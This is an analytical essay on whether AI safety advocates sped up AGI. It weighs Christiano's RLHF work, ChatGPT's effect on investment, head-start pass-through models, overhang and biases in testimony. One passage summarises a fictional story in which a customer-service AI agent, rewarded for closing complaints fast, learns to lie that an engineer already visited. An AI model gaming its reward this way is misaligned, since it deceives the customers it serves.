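Habryka said that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described Anthropic's assistant seven months before ChatGPT was released. It reported that RLHF improved Anthropic's larger models on almost every test they were given without worked examples, so companies had little reason not to use it.

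He overlooked DeepMind. Its September 2022 paper *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human judgements. Irving, who had led the early language-model work on RLHF at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper. Sparrow therefore partly descends from Christiano's own circle, and Habryka had asked for examples that did not.

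Better examples come from academic research. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work that used human feedback as a reward for dialogue, translation and writing stories, some of it from before Christiano's first RLHF project in 2017. So the basic idea already existed. OpenAI's safety team showed that it worked well on large language models and supplied the software to do it.

Christiano's own candidate for a replacement was Schulman, who he thought would have built RLHF or something equally good. Schulman was a specialist in reinforcement learning who had moved to language models after GPT-3, and he confirmed that timing to Patel. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to sell AI. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

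A remark by Schulman supports Habryka's position. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, quotes him as saying that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, companies missed an enormous opportunity for three or four years, which makes it less safe to assume that someone would have picked up RLHF quickly.

Developers' later choices support Christiano, who had thought that if people ever did without RLHF, it would be because cruder alternatives worked just as well. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, report that by 2024 the published recipes had replaced the classic method with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. By 2025 the main component was large-scale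 reinforcement learning for reasoning. Human preferences became one ingredient among several, though laboratories that already knew how to apply reinforcement learning to language models presumably found the later steps easier.

Christiano conceded that most of the research he had hoped his work on RLHF would make possible did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and lost little.

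### What the money did afterwards

The reaction to ChatGPT was bigger than either man expected. In early February 2023, Reuters reported an estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

His guess about total investment was fairly accurate. Stanford University's AI Index counted about $189 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2023, not including most of what companies spent on their own projects. That was about a fifth less than in 2022, but investment rose to about $252 billion in 2024. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022, much the same in 2023, and about $230 billion in 2024. The formula assumes that investment grows steadily, which it did not, and gives no meaningful result for a year when investment shrinks.

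The boom is much easier to see in generative AI, which produces text and images. Private investment in it rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to about $25 billion. Habryka's $10 billion would be a bit under half of that rise, which is believable. But some of the money would have come anyway. Microsoft reportedly put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, and newspapers had already reported talks about a new investment in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

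Even so, if ChatGPT was responsible for $10 billion of the $25 billion, generative AI would have received $15 billion without it, so *f* is two thirds. The shift is then about 13 weeks with eightfold yearly growth and about 38 weeks with yearly doubling. Both are far above Christiano's range, because $10 billion is a much larger share of the money for generative AI than of the money for AI as a whole. Habryka's weight of 3 to 5 was a rough way to allow for this. But neither estimate is very reliable, because ChatGPT caused part of the eightfold growth and private investment excludes what Google spent on its own models.

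Christiano also doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion. Investors valued the company at about $29 billion in early 2023 and at more than $80 billion a year later. GPT-4 came out in between, but ChatGPT was the product that most people paid for, so his guess now looks too low.

### A few days each

Long after publishing the essay, Christiano added a footnote with a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He added that bringing a wake-up call like ChatGPT forward by a week did no major harm and might even have been good.

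Conjecture, a London company that works on AI alignment, had already argued against this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), published three weeks after the essay. It argued that people are too quick to assume someone else would have done their work. It said markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and before ChatGPT there were few cutting-edge researchers and little commercial pressure on them. For example, players of the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step, for a few years before it became widely known. Conjecture allowed that something like RLHF might have come eventually, but said that what seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to another.

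It also warned that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the total would soon be large. If a hundred people each brought AGI forward by four days and their effects added up, it would arrive more than a year sooner. The effects may not add up, because if one person hadn't done the work, a colleague often would have. Many of the top 100 were also not safety advocates. The figure of a few days for Christiano therefore can't serve as an estimate of the whole movement's effect.

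Conjecture also argued that progress is exponential for a while, so a small early push has large consequences later. A graph in its essay shows two curves drawing further apart, but the growing vertical gap is the difference in how capable AI is on a given day. Moving an exponential curve one week earlier makes every later milestone come one week earlier. An early push saves more time than that only if it makes the curve steeper, for example by persuading more companies to compete. If AGI was ten years away and ChatGPT permanently raised the growth rate by 1% of its value, AGI would come about five weeks sooner, on top of any shift from the first burst of money.

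## Does an earlier start bring an earlier finish?

Even if the safety movement got people working seriously on AGI years earlier than they otherwise would have, AGI might not arrive that many years sooner, because late starters may need less time. The pass-through, the fraction of a head start that becomes an earlier arrival, could be close to one or close to zero. Two people who agree completely about the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI can therefore give very different estimates of how many years sooner AGI will arrive.

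### How ten years could shrink to four

The commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* who expected a delay of under 48 months gave the fullest argument for a low pass-through. They began with Habryka's view as they understood it, which was that the movement helped start companies such as DeepMind that wanted to build AGI, not just slightly improve existing products. On this view, that made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training a general model, which would otherwise have looked silly, and the spending brought forward demand for better chips and algorithms.

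The commenter agreed that this had lost the world some time, but thought it had brought the start forward much more than the finish. Without the movement, gamers would still have had something like NVIDIA's 4090 graphics card by 2023, though probably with fewer of the circuits that speed up neural networks. Once somebody tried a large model on such hardware, the easy discoveries would come even faster than they did in reality. So even if the movement had made the start ten years earlier, the commenter expected AGI to arrive less than four years later without it, a pass-through below 0.4. Four years would be enough for one or two more generations of chips and for the engineering that has to happen in order.

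The argument fails if progress depends on a long chain of ideas, each building on the last, because cheap chips don't help much with that. The commenter thought little of the progress so far had depended on such a chain. In their view, researchers had mostly tried things at random or used designs that new hardware made practical, and several designs could have done the transformer's job. Mamba, a 2023 design that works quite differently, offers some support for this, since it matched transformers of similar size at predicting text. But Mamba's inventors knew what performance they had to match, which the first people to try would not have known.

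### A simple model

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes Bio Anchors, an influential forecasting model that can be adapted to this question. In Bio Anchors, training an AGI takes some amount of computation (or possibly no amount would be enough). New ideas steadily lower the amount required, while better hardware and larger budgets raise the amount available to developers. AGI becomes possible when the available computation reaches the required amount.

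To study head starts, suppose that hardware and algorithms improve every year whatever anyone thinks about AGI, but that spending grows only once serious work begins. Let *h*, *a* and *s* be the yearly growth rates of hardware, algorithms and spending, measured in doublings per year. If serious work begins in year *T*₀, and AGI needs a total of *R* doublings counted from year 0, then AGI arrives in the year *T* for which

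*hT* + *aT* + *s*(*T* − *T*₀) = *R*

Solving for *T* gives

*T* = (*R* + *sT*₀) / (*h* + *a* + *s*)

Starting one year earlier therefore brings AGI forward by *s* / (*h* + *a* + *s*) years. This fraction, the pass-through, is the share of yearly progress that comes from growing budgets.

As an illustration, if the computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years and spending triples every year, *h* is 0.4 and *s* is about 1.58. If algorithms don't improve, the pass-through is 0.80, so a five-year head start brings AGI forward by 4.0 years. If better algorithms also triple the value of each computation every year, and would do so anyway, the pass-through is 0.44 and the same head start brings AGI forward by 2.2 years.

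Suppose that people who start in year 0 take ten years, which at these rates means 35.7 doublings. By year 5, hardware and algorithms have already supplied 9.9 of those doublings, so people who start then have 25.8 left. These take them 7.2 years instead of ten, which accounts for the other 2.8 years, and they finish in year 12.2.

In the model, cheaper hardware alone can't cut a ten-year head start to four years. Chips become sixteen times better value over ten years, but tripling budgets every year gives the same gain in about two years, so starting ten years earlier would still mean finishing eight years earlier. To get below four, the commenter also needs to assume that algorithms improve without the AGI companies, or that late starters raise their spending faster than the early ones did.

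Published estimates are close to the illustrative rates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, and that the cost of training the largest models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. It also estimates that the computation a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. With these rates, the pass-through is 0.40, almost exactly the commenter's limit. Epoch's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives a pass-through between 0.31 and 0.50.

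But these low figures come from assuming that algorithms would have improved just as fast without the AGI companies, which is hard to believe. OpenAI published the best-known scaling laws for language models in 2020, and in 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Other improvements, though, including the transformer, came from people working on translation. If some progress in algorithms happens only after serious work begins, a later start delays that progress as well as the spending, and the pass-through rises.

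| Progress in algorithms | Pass-through, illustrative rates | Pass-through, Epoch AI's rates | Value of a five-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it happens anyway | 0.44 | 0.40 | 2.0 to 2.2 years |
| Half of it waits for serious work | 0.67 | 0.64 | 3.2 to 3.3 years |
| There is none | 0.80 | 0.76 | 3.8 to 4.0 years |
| All of it waits for serious work | 0.89 | 0.87 | 4.4 years |

The result also depends on when spending slows down. If budgets grow more slowly as they get larger, the result depends mainly on how fast they are growing when AGI arrives. The capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta grew about 1.7-fold in 2025, to roughly $400 billion. If AGI arrives while budgets are growing at that rate, and algorithms would have improved anyway, the pass-through is only about 0.30. In the extreme case, spending in both worlds has reached the most that companies can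 afford, and the world that started earlier no longer gets any lead from larger budgets.

Late starters might also raise their budgets faster, because they can see sooner that large models are worth the money. In the worked example, they would have to increase spending ninefold every year instead of threefold to finish in year 10 with everyone else. That growth is extremely fast, but small budgets can grow a lot in a year.

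It is also unclear when serious work began. Epoch found that the computation used for notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, roughly keeping pace with improvements in chips, and about every six months after that. So budgets started to climb around the beginning of the deep-learning boom, when DeepMind was a tiny startup and OpenAI did not exist. It is therefore hard to believe that the safety movement gave AI a ten-year head start. The movement may still have made budgets grow faster later on, but the formula for an earlier start doesn't cover that change in *s*.

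### Would a three-month delay to ChatGPT have delayed AGI by three months?

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had an argument online about a much smaller head start. He thought that a careful AI company at the front of the field could do a lot of good. A commenter replied that such a company makes its rivals hurry, and guessed that Anthropic's existence had taken 3–5 months off timelines, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a competitor. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, so he was not a neutral judge.)

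Karnofsky thought it was "a big leap" to conclude that if a product came out a certain number of months sooner, AGI would too. The commenter thought that number was, if anything, a minimum for AGI. An earlier release brings in money, talent and chip orders sooner, and AI also speeds up AI research, so the gains compound.

Karnofsky replied that the comparison should hold GPT-4's release date fixed. If OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT by a few months, research would have continued. The companies that mattered most were already active and had enough money to go at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned just as much.

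Karnofsky described two pictures of what drives investment. In one, ChatGPT created so much excitement that money and people arrived as fast as they could from then on, so an earlier release would bring AGI forward by the same amount. In the other, investors respond to the abilities of the best AI they can see, so ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered because GPT-4 was already on the way. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between, which means that releasing ChatGPT three months earlier would bring AGI forward by less than three months. He also pointed out that a later ChatGPT would have delayed politicians' interest in AI, so the earlier release may have brought regulation forward too.

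The commenter could have replied that Anthropic hurried GPT-4 too. If so, holding GPT-4's release date fixed leaves out part of the effect. GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out, but a rival could still have shortened the months of testing before GPT-4's release.

Karnofsky also did not see how the effect could be more than three months. The demonstrations and investments the commenter had in mind would almost certainly have happened before AGI anyway, so bringing them forward by three months brings AGI forward by three months at most.

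He was right that compounding doesn't change this. As with Conjecture's two curves, the gap in capability widens while the gap in time stays the same. But compounding weakens the case that the finish comes less than three months earlier, because compounding progress depends less on outside factors such as the price of chips.

The effect could exceed three months only if the release made progress permanently faster. The commenter suggested that one more leading company shows others that competing is possible. That is reasonable, but it needs an example of a company that entered because of the earlier date and would not otherwise have entered a few months later.

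### OpenAI's argument for hurrying

Some people at OpenAI in its early years thought that building AI sooner would make it safer. They worried about a hardware overhang, in which AI developed slowly while chips kept improving, so that when people eventually built it, they could scale it up explosively, with very disruptive results. They thought that if AI were built while computing was still expensive, later progress would have to be slower.

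Christiano, who worked there, described this argument in his 2023 essay defending his work on RLHF. In hindsight, he thought the effect had been real, and he guessed that it mattered more than all the additional direct work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier. But he did not think this justified the hurry, because faster progress had other, larger downsides, particularly that it gave the safety community less time to grow. The community was tiny five years earlier, so the direct work it lost may have been small compared with what a much larger community could have done later.

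Early development can also add to the overhang it is supposed to prevent. When AI makes money, companies order more chips, and chipmakers build more factories. One LessWrong user argued that AI had sped up chip manufacture so much that the argument from overhang had become almost indefensible. Someone who agreed pointed to attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants to supply data centres. In a different discussion, a user accepted that the boom had produced more AI chips, but thought that developing language models earlier still meant an earlier AGI and a slower takeoff. That could be right if the extra chips are few compared with those that would have piled up anyway, but none of the three gave figures.

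An overhang can also exist without any delay. The first AGI will probably use inefficient algorithms, and the chips that trained it may be able to run many copies of it. If those copies quickly find better algorithms, progress could be explosive even if AI development started early. Building AGI sooner leaves fewer chips for the copies to use, but it doesn't remove this risk.

### Have other technologies caught up after a delay?

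*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a 2023 search for similar cases in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A matching case had to show a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because the technology's main input had kept improving. The search found no good example.

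The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and the record did not improve much until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once people put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years and nearly reached the old trend, then stalled again. Few people put money into breaking this record, so it is a poor guide to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars.

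The bandwidth of optical cables fits the pattern better on a graph, because its growth paused and then caught up completely. But the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three new things to work at once, where earlier generations had mostly needed one. The US government banned alcohol and later lifted the ban, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that producers had suddenly become much more efficient.

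*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* was also posted on LessWrong, where people discussed navies between the world wars. The American navy may have shown something like overhang, but the other great powers' navies did not, and the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. AI Impacts kept its conclusion that overhang is uncommon, and thought AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause.

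This is good evidence against assuming that late starters will catch up completely. It is weaker evidence about a world without the safety movement, because AI Impacts asked about bans, and nobody would have banned AI in a world where nobody worried about it. Some of its explanations apply only to bans: governments rarely lift them fully, and they scare off investors and students. Its other explanation applies even without a ban, because AI companies are among the main buyers of the chips they need, and chips improve more slowly without their purchases.

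The simple model also doesn't require late starters to catch up completely. They begin from a higher level but then improve at the same rate as everyone else, so they never return to the old trend. In the worked example, they stay 2.2 years behind it.

AI's own history may offer a better comparison. Most researchers had little interest in neural networks in the 2000s, while gamers paid for ever faster graphics chips. In 2012 Hinton's students trained AlexNet on two ordinary gaming cards in under a week, and it cut the error rate in the main image-recognition contest from about 26% to 15%. Some of that jump surely came from hardware that had already been available for a while. But AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which researchers had released only in 2009, so lack of interest was not the only cause of the delay.

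### A quiet world without the movement

The story *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes a delay that disappears almost completely. Language models spread through help desks and purchasing departments while nobody talks about AGI. A telecoms company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, so the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologizes, and the industry responds to such incidents by adding dashboards. Hobbyists are the first to discover how much better models get with more data, and the large firms quietly copy them.

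The story's author calls it "merely a story" and warns against building arguments on fictional evidence, but some of its numbers can be checked. In the story, training a model as big as GPT-4 costs several million dollars by about 2026, instead of more than $100 million. Four years of better chips alone would cut the cost to about $33 million. If algorithms also improved at half the speed that Epoch estimated, the cost would fall to about $4 million. So the story depends on quite fast progress in algorithms by people who are not trying to build AGI, which is possible but not obvious.

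The story's increase in spending is harder to accept. Companies go from small, cheap models in 2025 to training runs costing billions of dollars at the beginning of 2027. In reality it took roughly five years to get from GPT-3, which cost about $5 million to train, to the first runs costing $1 billion. The large technology companies could afford to go faster, but they would also need data centres, electricity and engineers who had trained enormous models before. If scaling up took even two or three years longer than in the story, the movement would have brought AGI forward by that much.

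The story also assumes that people in its world would be careless. Besides removing Yudkowsky's influence, it supposes that Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, were never worried. Hinton said in 2023 that he had changed his mind about the danger because of how capable the models had become, and capable models would have appeared in that world too. Alan Turing warned as early as 1951 that machines might take control. Without the movement, there would probably have been fewer people working on safety, with less influence inside companies, but someone would have raised the alarm.

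The commenter with the 48-month estimate also thought people would care less about safety if the movement had never existed. In their view, the world lost a few years but got several leading companies that at least claim to take the problem seriously, and they were not very confident that this was a bad trade.

### What would the extra years have been good for?

Even if AI progressed faster after a late start, the extra years could still have been useful. In the worked example, the early starters reach AGI after ten years of serious work, while the late starters reach it after five quiet years and then 7.2 years of serious work. The late starters have five more years to prepare before serious work begins, but 2.8 fewer years to prepare while it is under way.

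With a pass-through of 0.44, the late start is better for safety if a quiet year is worth more than 0.56 of a year with real systems to study. That threshold is one minus the pass-through, so a pass-through of 0.80 would lower it to 0.20.

The 2.8 lost years are also the least valuable, because they would have been spent with the weakest systems. The late starters begin at the level the early starters reached after 2.8 years, and from then on both improve at the same speed. Christiano's experience suggests that time with weak systems was not worth much for the research he cared about, since most of the techniques he hoped to study did not work well even on models the size of GPT-3. An explosive ending requires late starters to raise their budgets faster than early starters did, and the years they lose would then include some with very capable systems.

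People disagree about how valuable a year with little AI development is because they disagree about how to make AI safe. The LessWrong user who expected early development to slow the takeoff thought a slower takeoff was more important than a later arrival of AGI, because researchers need to work with systems close to AGI. Someone who thinks alignment is mainly a theoretical problem will want as many years as possible before AGI and care less about which systems exist in the meantime.

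Quiet years are also useful only if somebody uses them. Without the movement, few people would have spent them on alignment, though computer security and the scientific understanding of neural networks would have improved anyway. People who regret the movement's part in founding the companies usually imagine a different alternative, in which the movement still gave its warnings but did not help to start DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In that world, people would have been ready to use the extra time. But if Habryka is right that talking about the danger itself made people want to build AGI, the warnings alone may have caused some of the head start.

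## How far can such statements be trusted?

Most of the evidence that safety advocates sped up AI is testimony. Testimony is more trustworthy when the speaker was in a position to know, gains nothing from being believed, makes a claim precise enough to be proved wrong, and reached it independently rather than picking it up from someone else. A person who is reliable about one event may not be reliable about another.

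### Altman on OpenAI and on DeepMind

Altman's 2023 post credited Yudkowsky with influence on both OpenAI and DeepMind, but Altman was much better placed to know about OpenAI, because he helped decide to start it. He had no part in DeepMind's first funding in 2010, when he was running a location-sharing app company. He may have heard the story from a good source, Peter Thiel, who later backed his first investment fund, but it is still hearsay. Yet other people have confirmed his claim about DeepMind, while nobody has confirmed his claim about OpenAI.

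People can also be wrong about their own motives. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Founding a company takes months of thought and leaves emails behind, so Altman should know his motives better than the shoppers knew theirs, although he was looking back more than seven years.

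Altman also had something to gain. Yudkowsky was the best-known critic of OpenAI's work, and a critic who caused the problem is easier to dismiss. Altman was publicly enthusiastic about AGI at the time, tweeting in December 2022 that the benefits were "well worth overcoming the great challenges to get there", according to the Bloomberg newsletter reposted by Digital Wala India. His post about Yudkowsky also flattered his own company, because helping to start OpenAI counts as accelerating AGI only if OpenAI accelerated it.

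Another of his recollections shows how founders can misremember the past. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that pursuing it was "cancelable". But Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for hundreds of millions of dollars, and Altman wrote cheerfully about AGI on his blog the next month. AGI was an unusual goal, but he exaggerated how unusual. This kind of exaggeration would also make Yudkowsky look more important, because the more isolated the early believers seem, the more credit goes to anyone who talked about AGI before them.

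Several former colleagues have accused Altman of dishonesty. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that briefly removed him in November 2023, said he had withheld information and was "in some cases outright lying to the board", as Fortune (2024) reported. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, which the New Yorker's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". These accusers have interests of their own, since Toner lost a fight with Altman, and Sutskever and Amodei now run rival companies. The accusations are a reason to give less weight to what Altman says about OpenAI without other evidence, but they matter little for his statements about DeepMind, where there are other witnesses.

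Altman's claim of "more than anyone else" would be hard to disprove because it has no unit and he named no runners-up. "Critical in the decision to start openai" is a bolder claim, because it is false if he and Musk would have gone ahead anyway.

His opinion of acceleration may have changed since. In November 2026 he and Greg Brockman asked AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This need not be a reversal, because he already wanted a slow takeoff in 2023 and such limits are one way to get one. If he has come to regret the speed, what he said about Yudkowsky would now be an accusation rather than praise, but that wouldn't make it any more or less accurate.

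### Confessions can flatter

American courts usually exclude hearsay, but they can admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true. Habryka's admission looks like such a statement, because his job is to spread the ideas he was blaming.

But people who say they sped up AI are also saying that they matter. A movement that brought AGI forward by ten years, rather than a week, would be one of the most important in history, and some people would find guilt easier to live with than irrelevance. Habryka was also explaining to hundreds of people why they were losing their offices, and a large harm made a better explanation than a small one. None of this makes him insincere. He had written much the same thing in notes three months earlier, so he didn't invent the argument for the occasion.

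The people who did the work tend to give lower estimates than observers do. Christiano put his own effect at a few days, and Tallinn thought his investments had made little difference to the pace. Habryka called the movement's effect large, and the estimate of five years came from an angry commenter. Part of the difference is that Christiano and Tallinn were talking about one person's work or money, while the others were talking about a whole movement. Those who did the work may also know better who else was ready to do the same thing, but they have more reason to play down their effect. Readers can't tell from the statements alone which of these matters more, though they can check Christiano's reasoning about ChatGPT because he published it.

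Habryka's "quite large" is almost impossible to disprove, because it could mean six months or fifteen years. His guess at total AI investment was better because it could be checked against later figures, which did not show it to be badly wrong. No reasons were given for the estimate of "around five years in expectation," so readers can't check it, even though it sounds precise.

### Tyler Cowen's reply

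Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is neither an AI founder nor a safety advocate. In April 2023 he quoted Habryka's admission in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and wrote that he would give it "a different valence". He accepted that the movement had influenced the founding of the companies, called the extent of its influence "truly remarkable", and offered his congratulations.

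Cowen was more pleased than Habryka partly because he thought safety could not be separated from progress, since nobody takes much interest in the safety of a technology that isn't advancing. He also mentioned that Anthropic was raising $5 billion to compete with OpenAI, and advised people to "solve for the equilibrium", meaning work out where everyone's incentives will eventually lead. In this case, a safety-minded company that needs billions of dollars will have to compete for the money.

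Cowen went on to call the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists "to this day", for a reason unrelated to who founded DeepMind. He thought people trust the national security establishment more on existential risk, much as American voters trust the Democrats more on Social Security. Even mentioning Social Security helps the Democrats, and in Cowen's view, the more people talk about AI killing everyone, the more power over AI goes to officials whose job is to worry about foreign rivals. He presumably expected those officials to speed AI up, though he didn't spell out that step.

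This is a prediction about politics after 2023, and it could come true even if the movement had no effect on the founding of any company. Cowen was reacting to Habryka's account of the history and gave no evidence of his own in the post. He does show that people can agree completely about what the movement did and still disagree about whether to apologize for it.

### People claim too much of the blame as well

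In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly published a study of 37 married couples living in student housing. Husbands and wives separately rated their own share of the responsibility for 20 activities, such as making breakfast and cleaning the house, by marking a point on a line from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband". If both judged correctly, their shares would add up to the full length of the line, or 100%. The average total was more than 100% for 16 of the 20 activities. Most couples claimed more than 100% between them, although the average excess was only a few per cent.

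Ross and Sicoly thought memory explained this better than vanity. People gave more examples of what they had done themselves than of what their spouses had done, and those with the most lopsided memories tended to claim the most. Vanity is a weaker explanation because the couples also claimed too much responsibility for bad things, such as causing arguments.

Later studies found the same tendency in couples and larger groups. In 1999 Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich reported that spouses claimed too much responsibility for both good and bad activities, but expected their partners to claim too much credit and too little blame. So people expect vanity from others, whose excessive claims come mostly from forgetting what other people did. Juliana Schroeder and colleagues found in 2016 that the excess grows with the size of the group, presumably because it is harder to keep many other people's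 work in mind. It may therefore be large in modern AI, to which thousands of people have contributed.

This pushes safety advocates' estimates up. Someone who has spent ten years on LessWrong remembers the arguments, the conferences and the friends who went to work at OpenAI, but knows much less about what engineers at Google or Baidu were doing in the same years. Blaming themselves doesn't protect advocates from this mistake, since the couples blamed themselves too. Political psychologists describe a related mistake in governments, which tend to see a rival's actions as a response to their own. Yudkowsky's remark that OpenAI "came out of" a safety conference may be an example.

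The bias affects Altman differently. He was crediting someone else, so if anything it would have led him to give Yudkowsky too little credit. But he may have overestimated OpenAI's share of AI progress, and therefore the importance of anyone who helped start it.

The test on married couples doesn't show how large the correction should be. If people overstate their influence by only a few per cent, an estimate of five years would hardly change. But the couples lived together and could watch each other work, and nobody has run the same test on people who think they changed the course of a technology.

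### After the fact, it looks as though it had to happen

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested how knowing the result changes people's judgement of what was likely. In one experiment, students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. As Yudkowsky explained to his readers in *Hindsight bias*, four groups were each told that a different one of these four outcomes had occurred, while a fifth group was told nothing about the outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

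| Outcome | Average probability from students told nothing | Average probability from students told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12% | 27% |

At most one of the four stories was true, yet each seemed more likely to the students who had heard it. In a second experiment, people who knew the outcome tried to answer as if they didn't, but still gave it too high a probability. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism" and found that people were mostly unaware of it.

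Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of those who don't. A smaller study by Pinto in 2024 found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. But in 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight, with many different designs, and found an average effect of 0.39. The bias is probably real but weaker than the table suggests.

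Hindsight can push estimates of a speed-up either way, because a counterfactual compares two probabilities and hindsight can raise either. For example, a well-informed observer in 2010 might have given DeepMind a 30% chance of success if its founders met Thiel and 15% if they didn't, a difference of 15 percentage points. Someone who knows that DeepMind succeeded might now put the chances at 60% and 15%, a difference of 45 points, and treat the meeting as a turning point in history. Someone else might put them at 60% and 50%, a difference of 10 points, because they think AGI was "in the air" and somebody was bound to fund it.

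Fischhoff also found that knowing the outcome changes which facts seem relevant. This should favour causes that make a good story, so hindsight probably inflates the credit given to single events like the introduction to Thiel. It could also lower estimates of the whole movement's effect, because now that large language models have worked, it is hard to imagine people ignoring them for another ten years. No experiment has tested this.

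A partial remedy is to look for what people expected beforehand. The makers of ChatGPT did not expect the boom. Willison (2025) quotes John Schulman as saying that he thought it would gain a following but "didn't expect it to reach this level of mainstream popularity". He also said this after the fact, but hindsight would tend to make him remember being less surprised than he was. His surprise suggests that critics are too harsh if they say the RLHF researchers should have known what would follow, even if the critics are right about what did follow.

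Hindsight makes advocates seem more to blame, whatever the size of their effect. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back on Fischhoff's paper, warns that seeing the past as unsurprising can leave people open to many surprises in the future. Advocates who think the founding of OpenAI was a predictable result of their warnings may be too confident that they can predict what their next warning will do.

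### Can three people each deserve all the credit?

Even if everyone remembered accurately, their claims of credit could add up to far more than the total impact, as they did for the two people with the phone and the address. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that counterfactuals are therefore a poor way to assign impact when several people are involved.

Suppose a company has a founder, an investor, and someone who introduced them. If all three act, the company starts 36 months sooner than anything similar would have. If any one of them doesn't, no time is gained. Each can truthfully say, "Without me, it would have taken another 36 months," but their claims add up to 108 months, three times the actual gain.

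The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, instead divides the 36 months among the three people. Each person's share is the average of what their arrival adds, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time. When all three are necessary, the last to arrive gets the full 36 months. Each person is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 12 months.

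In a more realistic version, the founder and the investor find each other without help, but later. Suppose the two alone would have gained 30 months, the introduction adds another 6, and no other pair achieves anything.

| Order of arrival | Founder | Investor | Introducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, investor, introducer | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| Founder, introducer, investor | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Investor, founder, introducer | 30 | 0 | 6 |
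| Investor, introducer, founder | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Introducer, founder, investor | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Introducer, investor, founder | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average, in months) | 17 | 17 | 2 |
| Counterfactual impact (in months) | 36 | 36 | 6 |

The counterfactual impacts add up to 78 months, while the Shapley values add up to 36, the real gain. EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists adding up to the real total as one of the method's advantages, along with giving equal credit for equal contributions.

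The method doesn't settle how much the introducer mattered, though. The 2 months come from assuming that the other two would have met six months later anyway, and people disagree about whether or when Hassabis and Thiel would have met without Yudkowsky. Shapley's method can divide the gain only after someone has specified what every possible group would have achieved, which nobody knows for real companies.

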